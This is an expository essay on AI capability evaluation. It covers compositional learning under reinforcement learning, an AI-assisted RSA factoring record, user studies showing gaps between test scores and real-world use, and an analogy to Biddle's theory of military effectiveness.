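Findings still conflict on whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. Yuan and colleagues found that it can. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained two versions of a small Qwen model on arithmetic in a number system with scrambled symbols. The worked examples for the first version included problems with two linked parts, while those for the second covered only single problems. Both versions then went through reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts. The first improved substantially, but the second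 did not improve at all, although it had the necessary skills. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this result is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' finding.

The results may differ because of how hard the first combinations were. Reinforcement learning of this kind compares several attempts at the same problem, here eight, and the model learns nothing if they all fail. A model that succeeds 1% of the time gets at least one success in $1-0.99^8$, or about 8%, of its groups of eight attempts. Starting with chains of two, as Yuan and colleagues appear to have done, would give the model more successes to learn from than starting with chains of three to five. Neither team tested this explanation.

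### Skills as steps in a graph

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares both kinds of training on the same models. It describes a task as a dependency graph, where each node is one use of a skill and an arrow from one node to another means the second needs the result of the first. For example, to insert 1, 2 and 3 into a sorted tree, a model uses the skill "insert" three times, each time on the tree left by the previous step, so the graph is a chain of three nodes.

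The team distinguishes three levels of difficulty:

- At level I, the model repeats one skill in a chain, so it has to stay accurate over many steps.
- At level II, the chain mixes different skills, such as inserting and deleting, and the model must apply each one to a result that another skill produced.
- At level III, the graph branches and merges. The model works on several parts separately and later has to find and combine their results, which may lie far back in its text.

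For the first two levels, He and colleagues used five common data structures, such as lists and sorted trees, for which a program can compute the correct answer. One copy of a 4-billion-weight Qwen model practised single operations, and another practised sequences of operations. Training lasted only 30 steps of 128 problems each. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and test problems had lengths of up to 30.

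Practice on single operations made the model better at them, but helped only slightly with sequences at level I and barely at all at level II. Practice on sequences made the model much better at sequences and about as good at single operations as the copy that had practised only those. Two other models, from the Llama and OLMo families, showed the same pattern at level II.

The contrast was sharpest at level III, which required splitting a list into ever smaller intervals, summarising each and merging the summaries. All versions of the model were nearly perfect at the individual steps. On the full task, the score of the copy trained on single steps soon fell to almost zero as the lists grew. The copy trained on full tasks did much better, but also declined sharply.

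Both copies trained for the same number of steps, but each sequence contains several operations, so the second copy practised the skills more often. The extra practice can't explain much of the gap, because the two copies ended up about equally good at single operations.

He and colleagues also explain mathematically why transfer is harder in one direction than in the other. Let $\varepsilon$ be the error rate on single operations drawn from the training data, and let $T$ be the number of steps in the combined task. They prove that

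$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \le C_T\,\varepsilon.$$

The factor $C_T$ measures how well the training data cover the situations that arise in the combined task. Each situation's ratio is the expected number of times it occurs in a correct run divided by its share of the training data, and $C_T$ is the largest of these ratios. It is at least $T$, the number of steps. With 30 steps, ideal coverage ($C_T = 30$) and a 1% error rate, the failure rate is therefore at most 30%. But if some situation occurs once in every run and makes up only one in 1,000 training examples, $C_T$ is at least 1,000. The limit is then above 100%, so the 1% error rate on single operations doesn't guarantee any success on the combined task.

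An example from the proof shows how large the gap can be between a model's performance on separate steps and on the combined task. A model has to insert the numbers 1 to 30 into a list in order. It gets every insertion right except the last, when the list already holds 29 numbers. It scores 97% when tested on the 30 insertions separately, but it always fails the combined task because every run ends with the insertion it can't do.

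At level III the theorem may not apply, because when two branches are ready, the model has to choose which to work on next, and single-step tasks never involve that choice. If the theorem doesn't apply, even a perfect score on single steps sets no limit on the failure rate.

If a mistake in the first step always ruins the combined task, a model can't get the first step wrong more often than it fails the whole task. A model that completes 95% of the sequences must therefore get at least 95% of the first steps right. The same minimum applies to a separate test of single operations only if the sequences begin with the kinds of operation in that test.

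These are worst-case limits, so they allow for the failures but don't prove that a particular model will have them. Training on single problems can help with combinations when the model has room to write out its reasoning. Xu and colleagues compared two versions of a 1.5-billion-weight model, one with extra reinforcement learning on ordinary problems. The version with extra training scored 2.3 points higher on single problems and 6.6 points higher on pairs of problems joined together. If the two parts of a pair were independent, multiplying their success rates would predict a gain of at most 4.6 points.

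In experiments by He and colleagues, practice on combinations brought only modest gains when the new task needed a skill the model had not practised, such as splitting points along two dimensions. They saw the same one-way transfer in a small test of requests that need several software functions. The function calls in that test don't use each other's results, so it covers only part of what makes combinations difficult.

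### What single-skill scores can hide

A model that scores 95% on each of two skills should succeed on about 90% of tasks that need both, if combining them adds no difficulty and errors are independent. In some of the experiments, models with skills this reliable scored near zero on the combined tasks, so high scores on single skills don't show that a model can use them together.

The same table can also hide an ability that a little training would bring out. For example, the main experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues used two methods of solving an equation, working forwards from the start or backwards from the result. One model saw worked examples of the forward method, another of the backward method, and a third saw a mixture. All three then went through reinforcement learning on about 1,000 harder problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on problems of that harder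 kind.

| Worked examples | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Backward method only | 24.5 | 50.8 |
| Forward method only | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| Both methods | 47.0 | 95.7 |

Before the extra training, the model with both methods scored lower than the model with only the forward one, because it chose between its methods more or less at random. Afterwards it usually chose the right one and led by 37 points. An evaluator who tested the three models only before this training would have wrongly predicted how they would rank after it. This matters a lot for a model with public weights, because anyone with modest computing power can train it this way.

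Testing a random sample of skill combinations, as Skill-Mix does, partly solves the problem of having too many to test. An evaluator who tries 400 random groups of four skills once each can estimate the average success rate to within five percentage points. But a sample of that size would probably miss rare combinations. If one group in 10,000 gave a model some dangerous ability, about 390 of the 3.9 million possible groups would do so, yet the sample would have only a 4% chance of including any of them.

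Almost all of this evidence comes from models with 0.5 to 30 billion weights, trained on narrow artificial tasks. Leading models were trained on far more combined tasks, so they will probably fail less often on common combinations. The results are more worrying for unusual combinations, which are also the least likely to appear in a benchmark.

### The RSA factoring records

In September 2026, two engineers working with AI agents broke a cryptography record that had stood since 2020. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a large number. To measure that difficulty, RSA Laboratories published a list of such products as a challenge. Before the engineers' result, the largest anyone had publicly factored was 829 bits long.

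*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September with Devin, the company's coding agent. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude. Both agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, the chips that also train AI models, and ran it on otherwise idle machines.

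Most of the parts were old. The 2020 record used the number field sieve, a method from around 1990, and the agents of 2026 also started from programs that other people had written. Programmers had been moving scientific software to graphics processors for well over a decade. The new parts were a version of the factoring software that worked on graphics processors, and the factors themselves. Weis said that many organisations with large stocks of such processors could now break 1,024-bit keys, so combining familiar parts had practical consequences.

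Separate tests would probably have missed this. A model asked to factor an 862-bit number by itself would fail, and a programming test doesn't specifically measure skill in cryptography. The result required knowledge of the method, the skill to rewrite a large program, long runs with many corrections, and a lot of computing power.

The agents' share of the credit is harder to judge. By the standard formula for the number field sieve, factoring an 896-bit number takes roughly seven times as much computation as factoring an 829-bit one, and newer hardware could supply much of the increase. Lu and Weis also chose the goal and had the machines. A team of specialists might have done the same without AI, but nobody had publicly done so in the six years before September 2026.

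## When do tests of the model overstate what it achieves in use?

A test score can overstate what a model will achieve in use when the people or software around it waste part of its ability. The engineers behind the RSA records had a precise goal, the machines they needed and an answer they could check with one multiplication. Most people who use a model have vaguer goals, fewer resources and answers that are harder to check. Some scaffolds also waste part of a model's ability, as context compression alone did in NanoHarness and the recursive scaffold did on LongCoT-mini's mathematics problems.

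### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten cases of someone falling ill in everyday life and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each case. Participants imagined that the case was their own, chose one of the five responses and named the conditions they had considered.

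The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

Given the full text of a case, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right response less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right response about as often as these participants, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which works out to slightly under half of its answers.

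The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations, well below their rate with the full text, partly because participants left out information. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 participants had left important details out of their opening message, and only seven of those 16 mentioned further symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

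Participants also had trouble using the advice. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were barely better at picking out the right suggestions than if they had chosen at random.

A rough calculation suggests that participants' failure to recognise relevant conditions mattered more than the models' failure to mention them. About 69% of conversations contained a relevant condition, but at most half as many final answers did. If the models had drawn out every detail and mentioned a relevant condition 95% of the time, but participants had still missed half of these, about 48% of answers would have been right, which is roughly the control group's level. If participants had recognised every relevant condition the models mentioned, they would have reached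 69%.

The comparison probably makes the models look somewhat better than they are. An answer counted as correct if it included any one relevant condition, so longer lists were more likely to be marked correct. The researchers also asked the models directly for conditions, which participants may not have done. The conversations took place between August and October 2024, with models that companies have since replaced. Newer models may ask better questions, but the study didn't test them.

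Two tests without real users failed to predict how well people would do with the models. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20%. The team also had GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and they did well in different cases than people did.

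### Experienced programmers

Experts can also lose time with a capable model, so lack of expertise can't be the whole explanation. METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects with which they had an average of five years' experience. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI, which mostly meant the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

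Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Beforehand, the programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut the time by 20%.

That result describes early 2025, and later evidence suggests that AI saves programmers time. METR started a second trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Ten programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). Another 47, newly recruited, took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the estimates probably understate the time saved, because many of the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing from the trial.

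Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks for which AI wasn't allowed. It had also become harder to measure the time spent on each task, since people often start an agent and then work on something else while it runs.

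An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), puts the overall speed-up in METR's data at 6%, with a range of 5% to 25% depending on the context. Adjusting for the missing tasks and people, with values deliberately chosen to favour high speed-ups, gives 20%.

The gains may be far larger inside an AI company. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this figure, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the total output of Anthropic's researchers. The estimate depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it. Even on this estimate, research output grew far less than the amount of code, because coding is only part of the job.

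### From code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of a gain in coding carries through to released software. They used data on more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, comparing each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active person from a year earlier.

Work on GitHub passes through several stages. Programmers save related changes as a "commit". They then open a "pull request" to ask others to review the changes and merge them into the project. A "release" is a version packaged for users. The table gives the percentage increase at each stage, 21 to 30 weeks after people adopted a tool.

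| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents that a programmer supervises | Agents that work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228.2 | 741.3 | 658.3 |
| Files changed | 50.8 | 187.0 | 52.4 |
| Commits | 35.9 | 109.1 | 33.6 |
| Pull requests | 11.0 | 65.5 | 71.8 |
| Projects worked on | 13.6 | 25.5 | 13.8 |
| Releases | 10.2 | 20.3 | not measured |

Adding up each row gives the paper's main result, that AI tools raised commits by about 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases by 30%. These figures slightly overstate the gap between commits and releases, because the researchers could not isolate how agents that work alone affected releases. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140% and releases by 30%.

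Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the human work that remains in the later stages. Someone still has to review each pull request, fit the changes together and decide when a version is ready. With supervised agents, the gain falls from 65.5% for pull requests to 20.3% for releases. The data don't show how much of this drop is due to review and how much to the other steps.

They also built a mathematical model of these stages. Suppose the output of one stage grows by a factor $A$, while human effort at the next stage stays the same. The next stage's output then grows by

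$$G = \left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\theta$ measures how strongly a stage depends on material from the previous stage, and $\sigma$ measures how easily extra material can replace human effort. The results for autocomplete, which only helps people write code, fit best with $\theta = 0.75$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, so $\rho = -3$. With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would multiply the next stage's output by only $0.25^{-1/3}$, or about 1.59. Applying the formula to all five later stages gives about 9% more releases.

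Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, so they probably help with later stages too, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer. The limit should loosen as tools take over more of the review. However, Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised, and it assumes that people don't shift their effort to the stage that needs it most. A count of releases also doesn't measure how much each one contains, so a version with twice as many new features still counts once.

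Reaching users is another bottleneck. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But new apps received no more ratings in total during their first three months, and the share with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people have too little time to find and try them.

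### Teams of agents

Software made of several agents can waste ability for similar reasons, since the agents have to divide the work, share what they know and combine the results. The largest controlled comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. It tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six benchmarks with the same tools, instructions and computing budget.

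Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents never communicated, and software simply joined their answers. In centralised teams, a lead agent handed out the work and checked it. In decentralised teams, the agents debated. Hybrid teams combined a lead agent with some direct discussion. The table gives the average success rate in percent. A few of the lowest team scores are calculated from the relative changes that Kim and colleagues report.

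| Benchmark | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9 | 63.1 | about 55 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | 34.7 | about 21 |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9 | 66.4 | about 56 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 52.2 | 51.1 | 44.4 |
| PlanCraft (planning in the game Minecraft) | 56.8 | 34.6 | 17.0 |

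Financial analysis can be split into parts, with one agent reading the news while another searches company filings and a third looks at operations. Centralised teams did best on this task, with a relative gain of 80.8% over a single agent. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the last, and every kind of team lost between 39% and 70% of the single agent's success rate. To build one item, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it in three turns. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see, so only the third agent had necessary work.

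Across all the benchmarks and kinds of team, the average effect was close to zero. Kim and colleagues propose that once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks, adding agents tends to bring no gain. The evidence for this threshold is weaker than the evidence for the contrast between finance and planning. Single agents scored well below 45% on web research and command-line tasks, yet teams gained little there. The statistical term behind the threshold was also no longer significant when the researchers allowed for having only six benchmarks.

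Each attempt had a budget of only about 4,800 reasoning tokens, so messages between agents left few for the work itself. Teams might do better with the millions of tokens that AISI allowed, although a single agent would benefit from them too.

Many reported gains from teamwork come from comparing a team with one run of a single agent, which uses less computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies. The team had beaten a single run in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these its lead disappeared when the single agent also got several attempts. In one of the studies, by Choi and colleagues, a single run was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents 71.5%. A simple majority vote on the agents' answers before the debate was right 74.7% of the time, so the debate lowered accuracy by about three points.

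Debate among agents that have all read the same material can't add information, although it does give them more computation. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with teams on questions that require several linked facts. With equal thinking budgets, single agents did as well as teams or better. Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when a single agent makes poor use of a long context, which fits the recursive scaffold's success with long inputs.

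Teams of programming agents also struggle because their members change the same code. In *CooperBench* (2026), two agents did worse than one agent with the same workload. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. In *AsynCodeBench* (2026), six of ten models improved by 7.8–22.7% in the best of four team arrangements, but the other four did worse than alone even in their best arrangement. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, fell from 93.6% alone to 86.7% in a team.

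Changing how agents work together can sometimes recover all the performance lost by splitting a task between them. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) reports a test with two conflicting requirements. One agent given both requirements satisfied them 60% of the time, while two agents working in parallel, each given one requirement, did so 19% of the time. When one agent finished its part and then handed the code to the other, the success rate returned to 60% at about the same cost as a single agent.

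Teams can also fail to use a right answer that one member already has. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams fell 6.3–41.1% short of their expert's performance even when the researchers told them which member was the expert. The agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did this more. Similarly, in the medical study, a relevant condition often came up in the conversation but was missing from the participant's answer.

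### Typical use and best use

Effective capability, $C_u$, is the most that user $u$ could get, but what people actually get depends on the arrangement they end up with, which includes what they tell the model and what they do with its reply. If user $u$ ends up with scaffold $H_u$ and budget $b_u$, the average result over $N$ users is

$$\bar{S}(M,T) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u=1}^{N} S(M, H_u, b_u, T).$$

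A test score can fall between this average and the best user's $C_u$, so the same test can overstate typical use and understate the most skilled use. In the medical study, the models' score of 94.9% was far above what participants achieved. But someone who typed in the whole case, asked for the likely conditions and copied the answer would have come close to that score.

The gap between the two figures depends partly on whether users can check the results, since extra attempts help only someone who can recognise a right answer. But checks don't solve every problem. In the experiment with conflicting requirements, parallel agents that could run the final tests still succeeded only 38% of the time, compared with 98% for a single agent with the same tests.

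A test can also mislead when it gives the model more or less information than users will. The test in the medical study gave the models details that real users left out, so the score was too high. ClawsBench without its context files gave models too little information, so its scores were far too low. Before running a test, an evaluator can get some idea of whether the score will be too high or too low by comparing the information the test gives the model with what users will give it.

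A bottleneck after the model's part of the work lowers results for skilled and unskilled users alike. Factoring a large number leaves almost nothing to do afterwards, because anyone can multiply the factors to check them, but a commercial program must still be reviewed, released and sold. A firm with spare reviewers will get more from the same coding agent than a firm whose reviewers are already overworked, even if both use it equally well.

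The figure an evaluator needs depends on the decision. A health service that plans to offer a chatbot to the public needs to know how typical patients will do with it and how badly the worst conversations go. When evaluating a dangerous ability, the results of the most skilled users matter more. If one user in 10,000 can make a model carry out a serious cyberattack, the average result hardly changes, but a million users would include about 100 who could do it.

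For programming, the evidence on skilled users is still poor. METR's second trial lost many of the keenest users, and METR warns that people answer complex quantitative survey questions inaccurately. Demirer and colleagues found that commits rose by 199% among people who adopted Claude Code and by 43% among those who adopted GitHub's supervised agent. They could not tell whether the difference came from the tool or from the people who chose it.

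## Does the way weapons are used matter more than the weapons?

Military planners and AI evaluators have a similar problem. Planners can count tanks and test guns in advance, but the effect of these weapons in battle also depends on how both sides use them. Before the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait, analysts tried to forecast the coalition's losses. According to *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996), the best published forecast was about three times too high, most were more than ten times too high, and some official ones were reportedly more than 200 times too high.

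Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist, thinks such forecasts fail because they count troops and weapons but leave out how armies fight. His book *Military Power* (2004) develops this idea into a general theory of land battles.

### The modern system

Doctrine is an armed force's agreed principles for how it organises and fights. Force employment means the doctrine and tactics by which an army actually uses its people and equipment. Biddle argues that one pattern of force employment, the "modern system", has been central to land warfare since 1918. For small units, it requires:

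- **Cover and concealment:** soldiers use the ground to stop enemy fire or to stay out of sight.
- **Dispersion:** they spread out, so that one shell can't kill many of them.
- **Suppression:** some units fire at the enemy to keep it from shooting while others move.
- **Independent manoeuvre:** small groups choose their own routes, because troops who hide and spread out can't advance in ranks.
- **Combined arms:** infantry, tanks and artillery work together to make up for each other's weaknesses. For example, infantry can deal with hidden anti-tank teams that a tank crew can't see.

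On a larger scale, commanders arrange their defences in depth, hold back reserves, and concentrate forces at some points while thinning them out at others.

Many armies never learn to use their weapons well, partly for political reasons. In *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, Biddle and Long describe how rulers who fear a coup may rotate commanders often, promote officers for loyalty and restrict communication between them. These measures protect the ruler but make it harder for officers to learn their jobs.

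An invented example shows why deadlier weapons should make the modern system more valuable. Suppose soldiers advance at 100 metres a minute, and the enemy has a 10% chance of hitting a soldier during each minute in view. Against a gun with a range of 500 metres, a soldier who walks in the open is in view for five minutes and has a $0.9^5$, or 59%, chance of getting through. A soldier who uses cover well enough to be in view for only a tenth of the time has a 95% chance. If the gun's range increases to 3,000 metres, the chances drop to 73% for the soldier using cover and 4% for the one in the open.

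History offers some support for this reasoning. According to the Dupuy Institute, the military historian Trevor Dupuy found that daily casualty rates fell as weapons grew deadlier, because armies changed how they fought.

Biddle's theory predicts that new weapons will widen the gap between armies that master the modern system and those that don't, but will change little when both sides have mastered it. It also predicts that having more soldiers will help an army only if it can keep them alive long enough to use them.

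The book tests the theory with historical cases, statistics on battles and computer simulations. The Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, a review of the book, explains that Biddle chose three cases that seemed to favour theories based on numbers or technology:

- In Operation Michael, in March 1918, German troops broke through British lines on the Somme, although the weapons of the time had produced years of stalemate.
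- In Operation Goodwood, in July 1944, the British failed to break out of Normandy. A German force with only 230 tanks destroyed 500 British and Canadian ones.
- Desert Storm was the Coalition's 1991 campaign against Iraq.

The review concludes that Biddle's theory did better than its rivals in every test. The choice of hard cases makes this more impressive, but three cases can't show how often the theory holds.

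### Why did the Coalition lose so few people?

The Coalition sent about 795,000 troops to the Gulf and lost 240, fewer than one in 3,000. By Biddle's estimate, this was less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967 and less than a twentieth of Germany's in Poland and France in 1939–40. Few people doubted the Coalition would win, so Biddle sought to explain its unusually low losses. *Victory Misunderstood* considers five common explanations and finds each too weak on its own.

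- **Air power:** six weeks of bombing destroyed about 48% of Iraq's tanks, but some 2,000 survived. The Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, lost less than 24% of its tanks and fought back when American ground troops attacked.
- **Better tanks:** most of the US Marines' tanks were 1960s models without thermal sights, which detect heat, yet the Marines lost fewer tanks than the Army did. In mock battles at an Army training centre in California, American units with modern M1A1 tanks almost always lose to a highly skilled opposing force with simulated Soviet T-72s.
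- **Outflanking:** the Coalition went around Iraq's border defences, but its main battles with the Republican Guard were frontal attacks on prepared positions.
- **Numbers:** at Medina Ridge, an American brigade attacked an Iraqi brigade of about the same size and destroyed it without a single American death.
- **Iraqi incompetence:** Iraqi troops fought badly, but so did the losing side in several earlier wars in which the winners' loss rate was at least ten times as high.

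The Iraqis may have been less skilled than the armies Israel defeated in 1967. This argument is the hardest to check because, as Biddle admits, nobody can measure differences in skill precisely.

The size of the puzzle also depends on how many Iraqis fought. In 1967, Arab forces with 2,250 tanks destroyed about 300 Israeli ones. Biddle estimates that between 1,200 and 4,100 Iraqi armoured vehicles resisted in 1991. At the 1967 rate, they would have destroyed between 160 and 547 Coalition vehicles, which is four to nearly fourteen times the roughly 40 that the Coalition lost.

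### Re-running the battle of 73 Easting

Biddle's own explanation is that American technology made Iraqi mistakes far more damaging than similar mistakes had been in earlier wars. The main example is a battle on 26 February 1991 near a map line called 73 Easting. Three American cavalry troops with 68 armoured vehicles attacked a Republican Guard brigade during a sandstorm. They destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and lost one vehicle and one soldier to Iraqi fire.

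The Iraqis had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. These piles couldn't stop a tank shell, and in a flat desert they revealed the tanks' positions from thousands of metres away. Thermal sights let American gunners see the tanks through the storm.

Iraqi outposts also failed to warn the main force. After weeks of bombing, Iraqi crews had learned to stay out of their vehicles and to take shelter during an attack, so many vehicles were probably empty when the American tanks opened fire.

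Researchers had reconstructed the battle in detail from interviews, documents and surveys of the ground. This allowed them to rerun it in Janus, a US Army combat simulation, while changing the Iraqi errors, the American technology or the American formation. The table gives the results Biddle reports.

| Scenario | Iraqi positions | Warning reaches Iraqi force | US thermal sights | US control of the air | US vehicles lost |
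|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | poor | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| A | good | yes | yes | yes | almost 50 |
| B | good | no | yes | yes | 5 |
| C | poor | yes | yes | yes | about 2 |
| D | poor | yes | no | yes | 39 |
| E | poor | no | no | yes | 16 |
| F | poor | no | no | no | 40 |
| G: US formation strung out | poor | no | yes | yes | more than 25 |

In scenario A, the Iraqi tanks sit in sloping trenches deep enough to hide their turrets, and move up to fire only when their crews see a target. The Americans can't use the long range of their thermal sights because they have nothing to aim at. The fight begins at short range against Iraqi crews who are ready, and Iraqi losses fall from 86 vehicles to about 30.

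The effects of the two Iraqi errors interacted strongly. Either error alone was enough for the American weapons to destroy the defence. Compared with the base case, the Americans lost three more vehicles when only the Iraqi positions were better, no more when only the warning worked, and about 48 more when both errors were corrected. The combined effect is much larger than the separate effects added or multiplied together, since better positions alone raised losses by a factor of 2.5 and both corrections raised them by a factor of about 25.

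The value of correcting a mistake also depends on the attacker's technology. When the Iraqi positions are poor, a working warning makes no difference against attackers with thermal sights, but attackers without them lose 23 more vehicles. Better technology therefore raises the skill the defenders need to avoid disaster. Biddle describes technology as a "wedge" that drives skilled and unskilled armies apart.

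In simulations that start from the historical battle, correcting both Iraqi errors adds about 48 American losses, removing both American technologies adds 38, and making the American formation worse adds at least 23. All three mattered, and the simulations don't justify calling any one of them the real cause or saying that doctrine outweighs hardware.

*Military Power* goes further than the 1996 article, suggesting that force employment has mattered more than either technology or numbers in twentieth-century warfare. A reviewer, in *Military Power* (2005), describes a weaker claim, that the book gives force employment as big a role as numbers and technology. The simulations fit this weaker claim better.

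Scenario A may also overestimate the losses a better Iraqi army would have inflicted. Janus gives every crew American-level skill unless the user adds mistakes, so the army in scenario A is far better than Iraq's would have been with two faults corrected. The result also depends on exactly how the defenders dig in. When the US Army ran its own simulations with positions that hid the body of each tank but not its turret, the results looked much more like those of scenarios B and C.

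The simulated Americans also followed their historical routes in every scenario. An officer who fought in the battle told Biddle the plan would have been the same with or without the changes. But a real commander who had lost a dozen vehicles might well have stopped and called for artillery.

In Biddle's simulations, each of two Iraqi errors and two technologies could be present or absent, and the Americans could use either of two formations. That makes 32 combinations, of which Biddle reports only eight. None of the eight has an error-free defence facing attackers without the advanced technology, so the simulations don't test the claim that new weapons matter little between skilled armies.

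### The critics of 1997

The journal *International Security* published three critiques of Biddle's article in 1997. Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, summarises and answers them.

Daryl Press argued that either American skill or American technology alone would have been enough to produce the outcome. At Burqan, US Marines with older equipment defeated an Iraqi attack without loss. At Wadi al-Batin, Iraqi tanks fought at short range and still lost heavily. Press attributed this to the M1 tank's armour.

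Biddle replies that the Marines at Burqan were mostly defending, and that defenders have often won with few losses. Most of the war's ground combat was attacks on prepared positions, in which the attacker usually suffers far heavier losses. At Wadi al-Batin, the Iraqis had at least 76 T-72 tanks but scored only four to 11 hits with them at close range. A few of those hits struck the thinner armour on the sides or rear, and the Americans lost four M1s. The battle therefore can't show that technology would have been enough against skilled defenders.

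Press and Biddle also wanted to explain different things. Press asked why the Coalition's victory in 1991 was so one-sided, and put the Six-Day War in the same category. Biddle accepts that a difference in skill alone produced Israel's one-sided victory in 1967, so Press may be right about what made the 1991 victory one-sided. But the Coalition's loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's, and Press's two battles do little to explain why it was so much lower.

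Thomas Keaney gave more of the credit to air power, as did Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts in a joint article. In their view, bombing had left the Iraqis unable to move, coordinate or resist effectively. Biddle points out that about five Iraqi divisions moved into the path of the American attack after the ground war began. Iraqi troops had also fought poorly against Iran in the 1980s, when they faced no serious threat from the air.

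This is good evidence that bombing did not create Iraq's lack of skill. But Biddle's own account of the empty vehicles shows that bombing made that lack of skill more damaging to Iraq, so the two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests.

Keaney also objected that 73 Easting was not a typical battle. It involved only about 100 of the 1,200 or more armoured vehicles in the Iraqi blocking force. Biddle replies that the other battles against this force ended in much the same way. That shows the result was typical, but the estimates of what would have happened with better Iraqi tactics or worse American equipment still come from 73 Easting alone.

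Mahnken and Watts proposed "situation awareness", or knowing what is happening on the battlefield, as a better explanation. Biddle thinks such awareness comes partly from skill and equipment. The Iraqi attacks at Khafji and Burqan surprised the Coalition, but both failed, so a temporary lack of awareness did not make the Coalition lose either battle.

### Statistics from hundreds of battles

A theory about a century of warfare also needs evidence from many battles. Biddle and Long analysed 223 battles fought since 1900. They measured each result by the loss exchange ratio, the attacker's casualties divided by the defender's. A ratio of 0.5 means the attacker suffered one casualty for every two the defender suffered.

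Their first model used the attacker's share of the troops, the numbers of tanks, aircraft and guns per soldier, and how democratic each side was. It explained only 4% of the variation in the logarithm of the ratio. Adding education, recent coups and culture raised that figure to 42%. Neither outnumbering the enemy nor having more tanks or aircraft per soldier had a statistically significant effect in any version of the model.

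Most of the improvement comes from the measure of culture, and without it the share explained drops to 8%. These results may therefore be weaker evidence against theories based on numbers and weapons than they seem. Biddle and Long used each country's main religion as a rough stand-in for culture. The two most important pairings were in practice the United States against Japan and North Korea, and Israel against Arab forces.

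The analysis therefore shows mainly that the United States and Israel did unusually well in these wars, for reasons that the other variables don't capture. Better tactics could explain this, but so could better weapons, because the data record how many tanks each side had and not how good they were. Biddle and Long also didn't measure force employment directly. They assumed that variables such as education and relations between soldiers and politicians are among its deeper causes.

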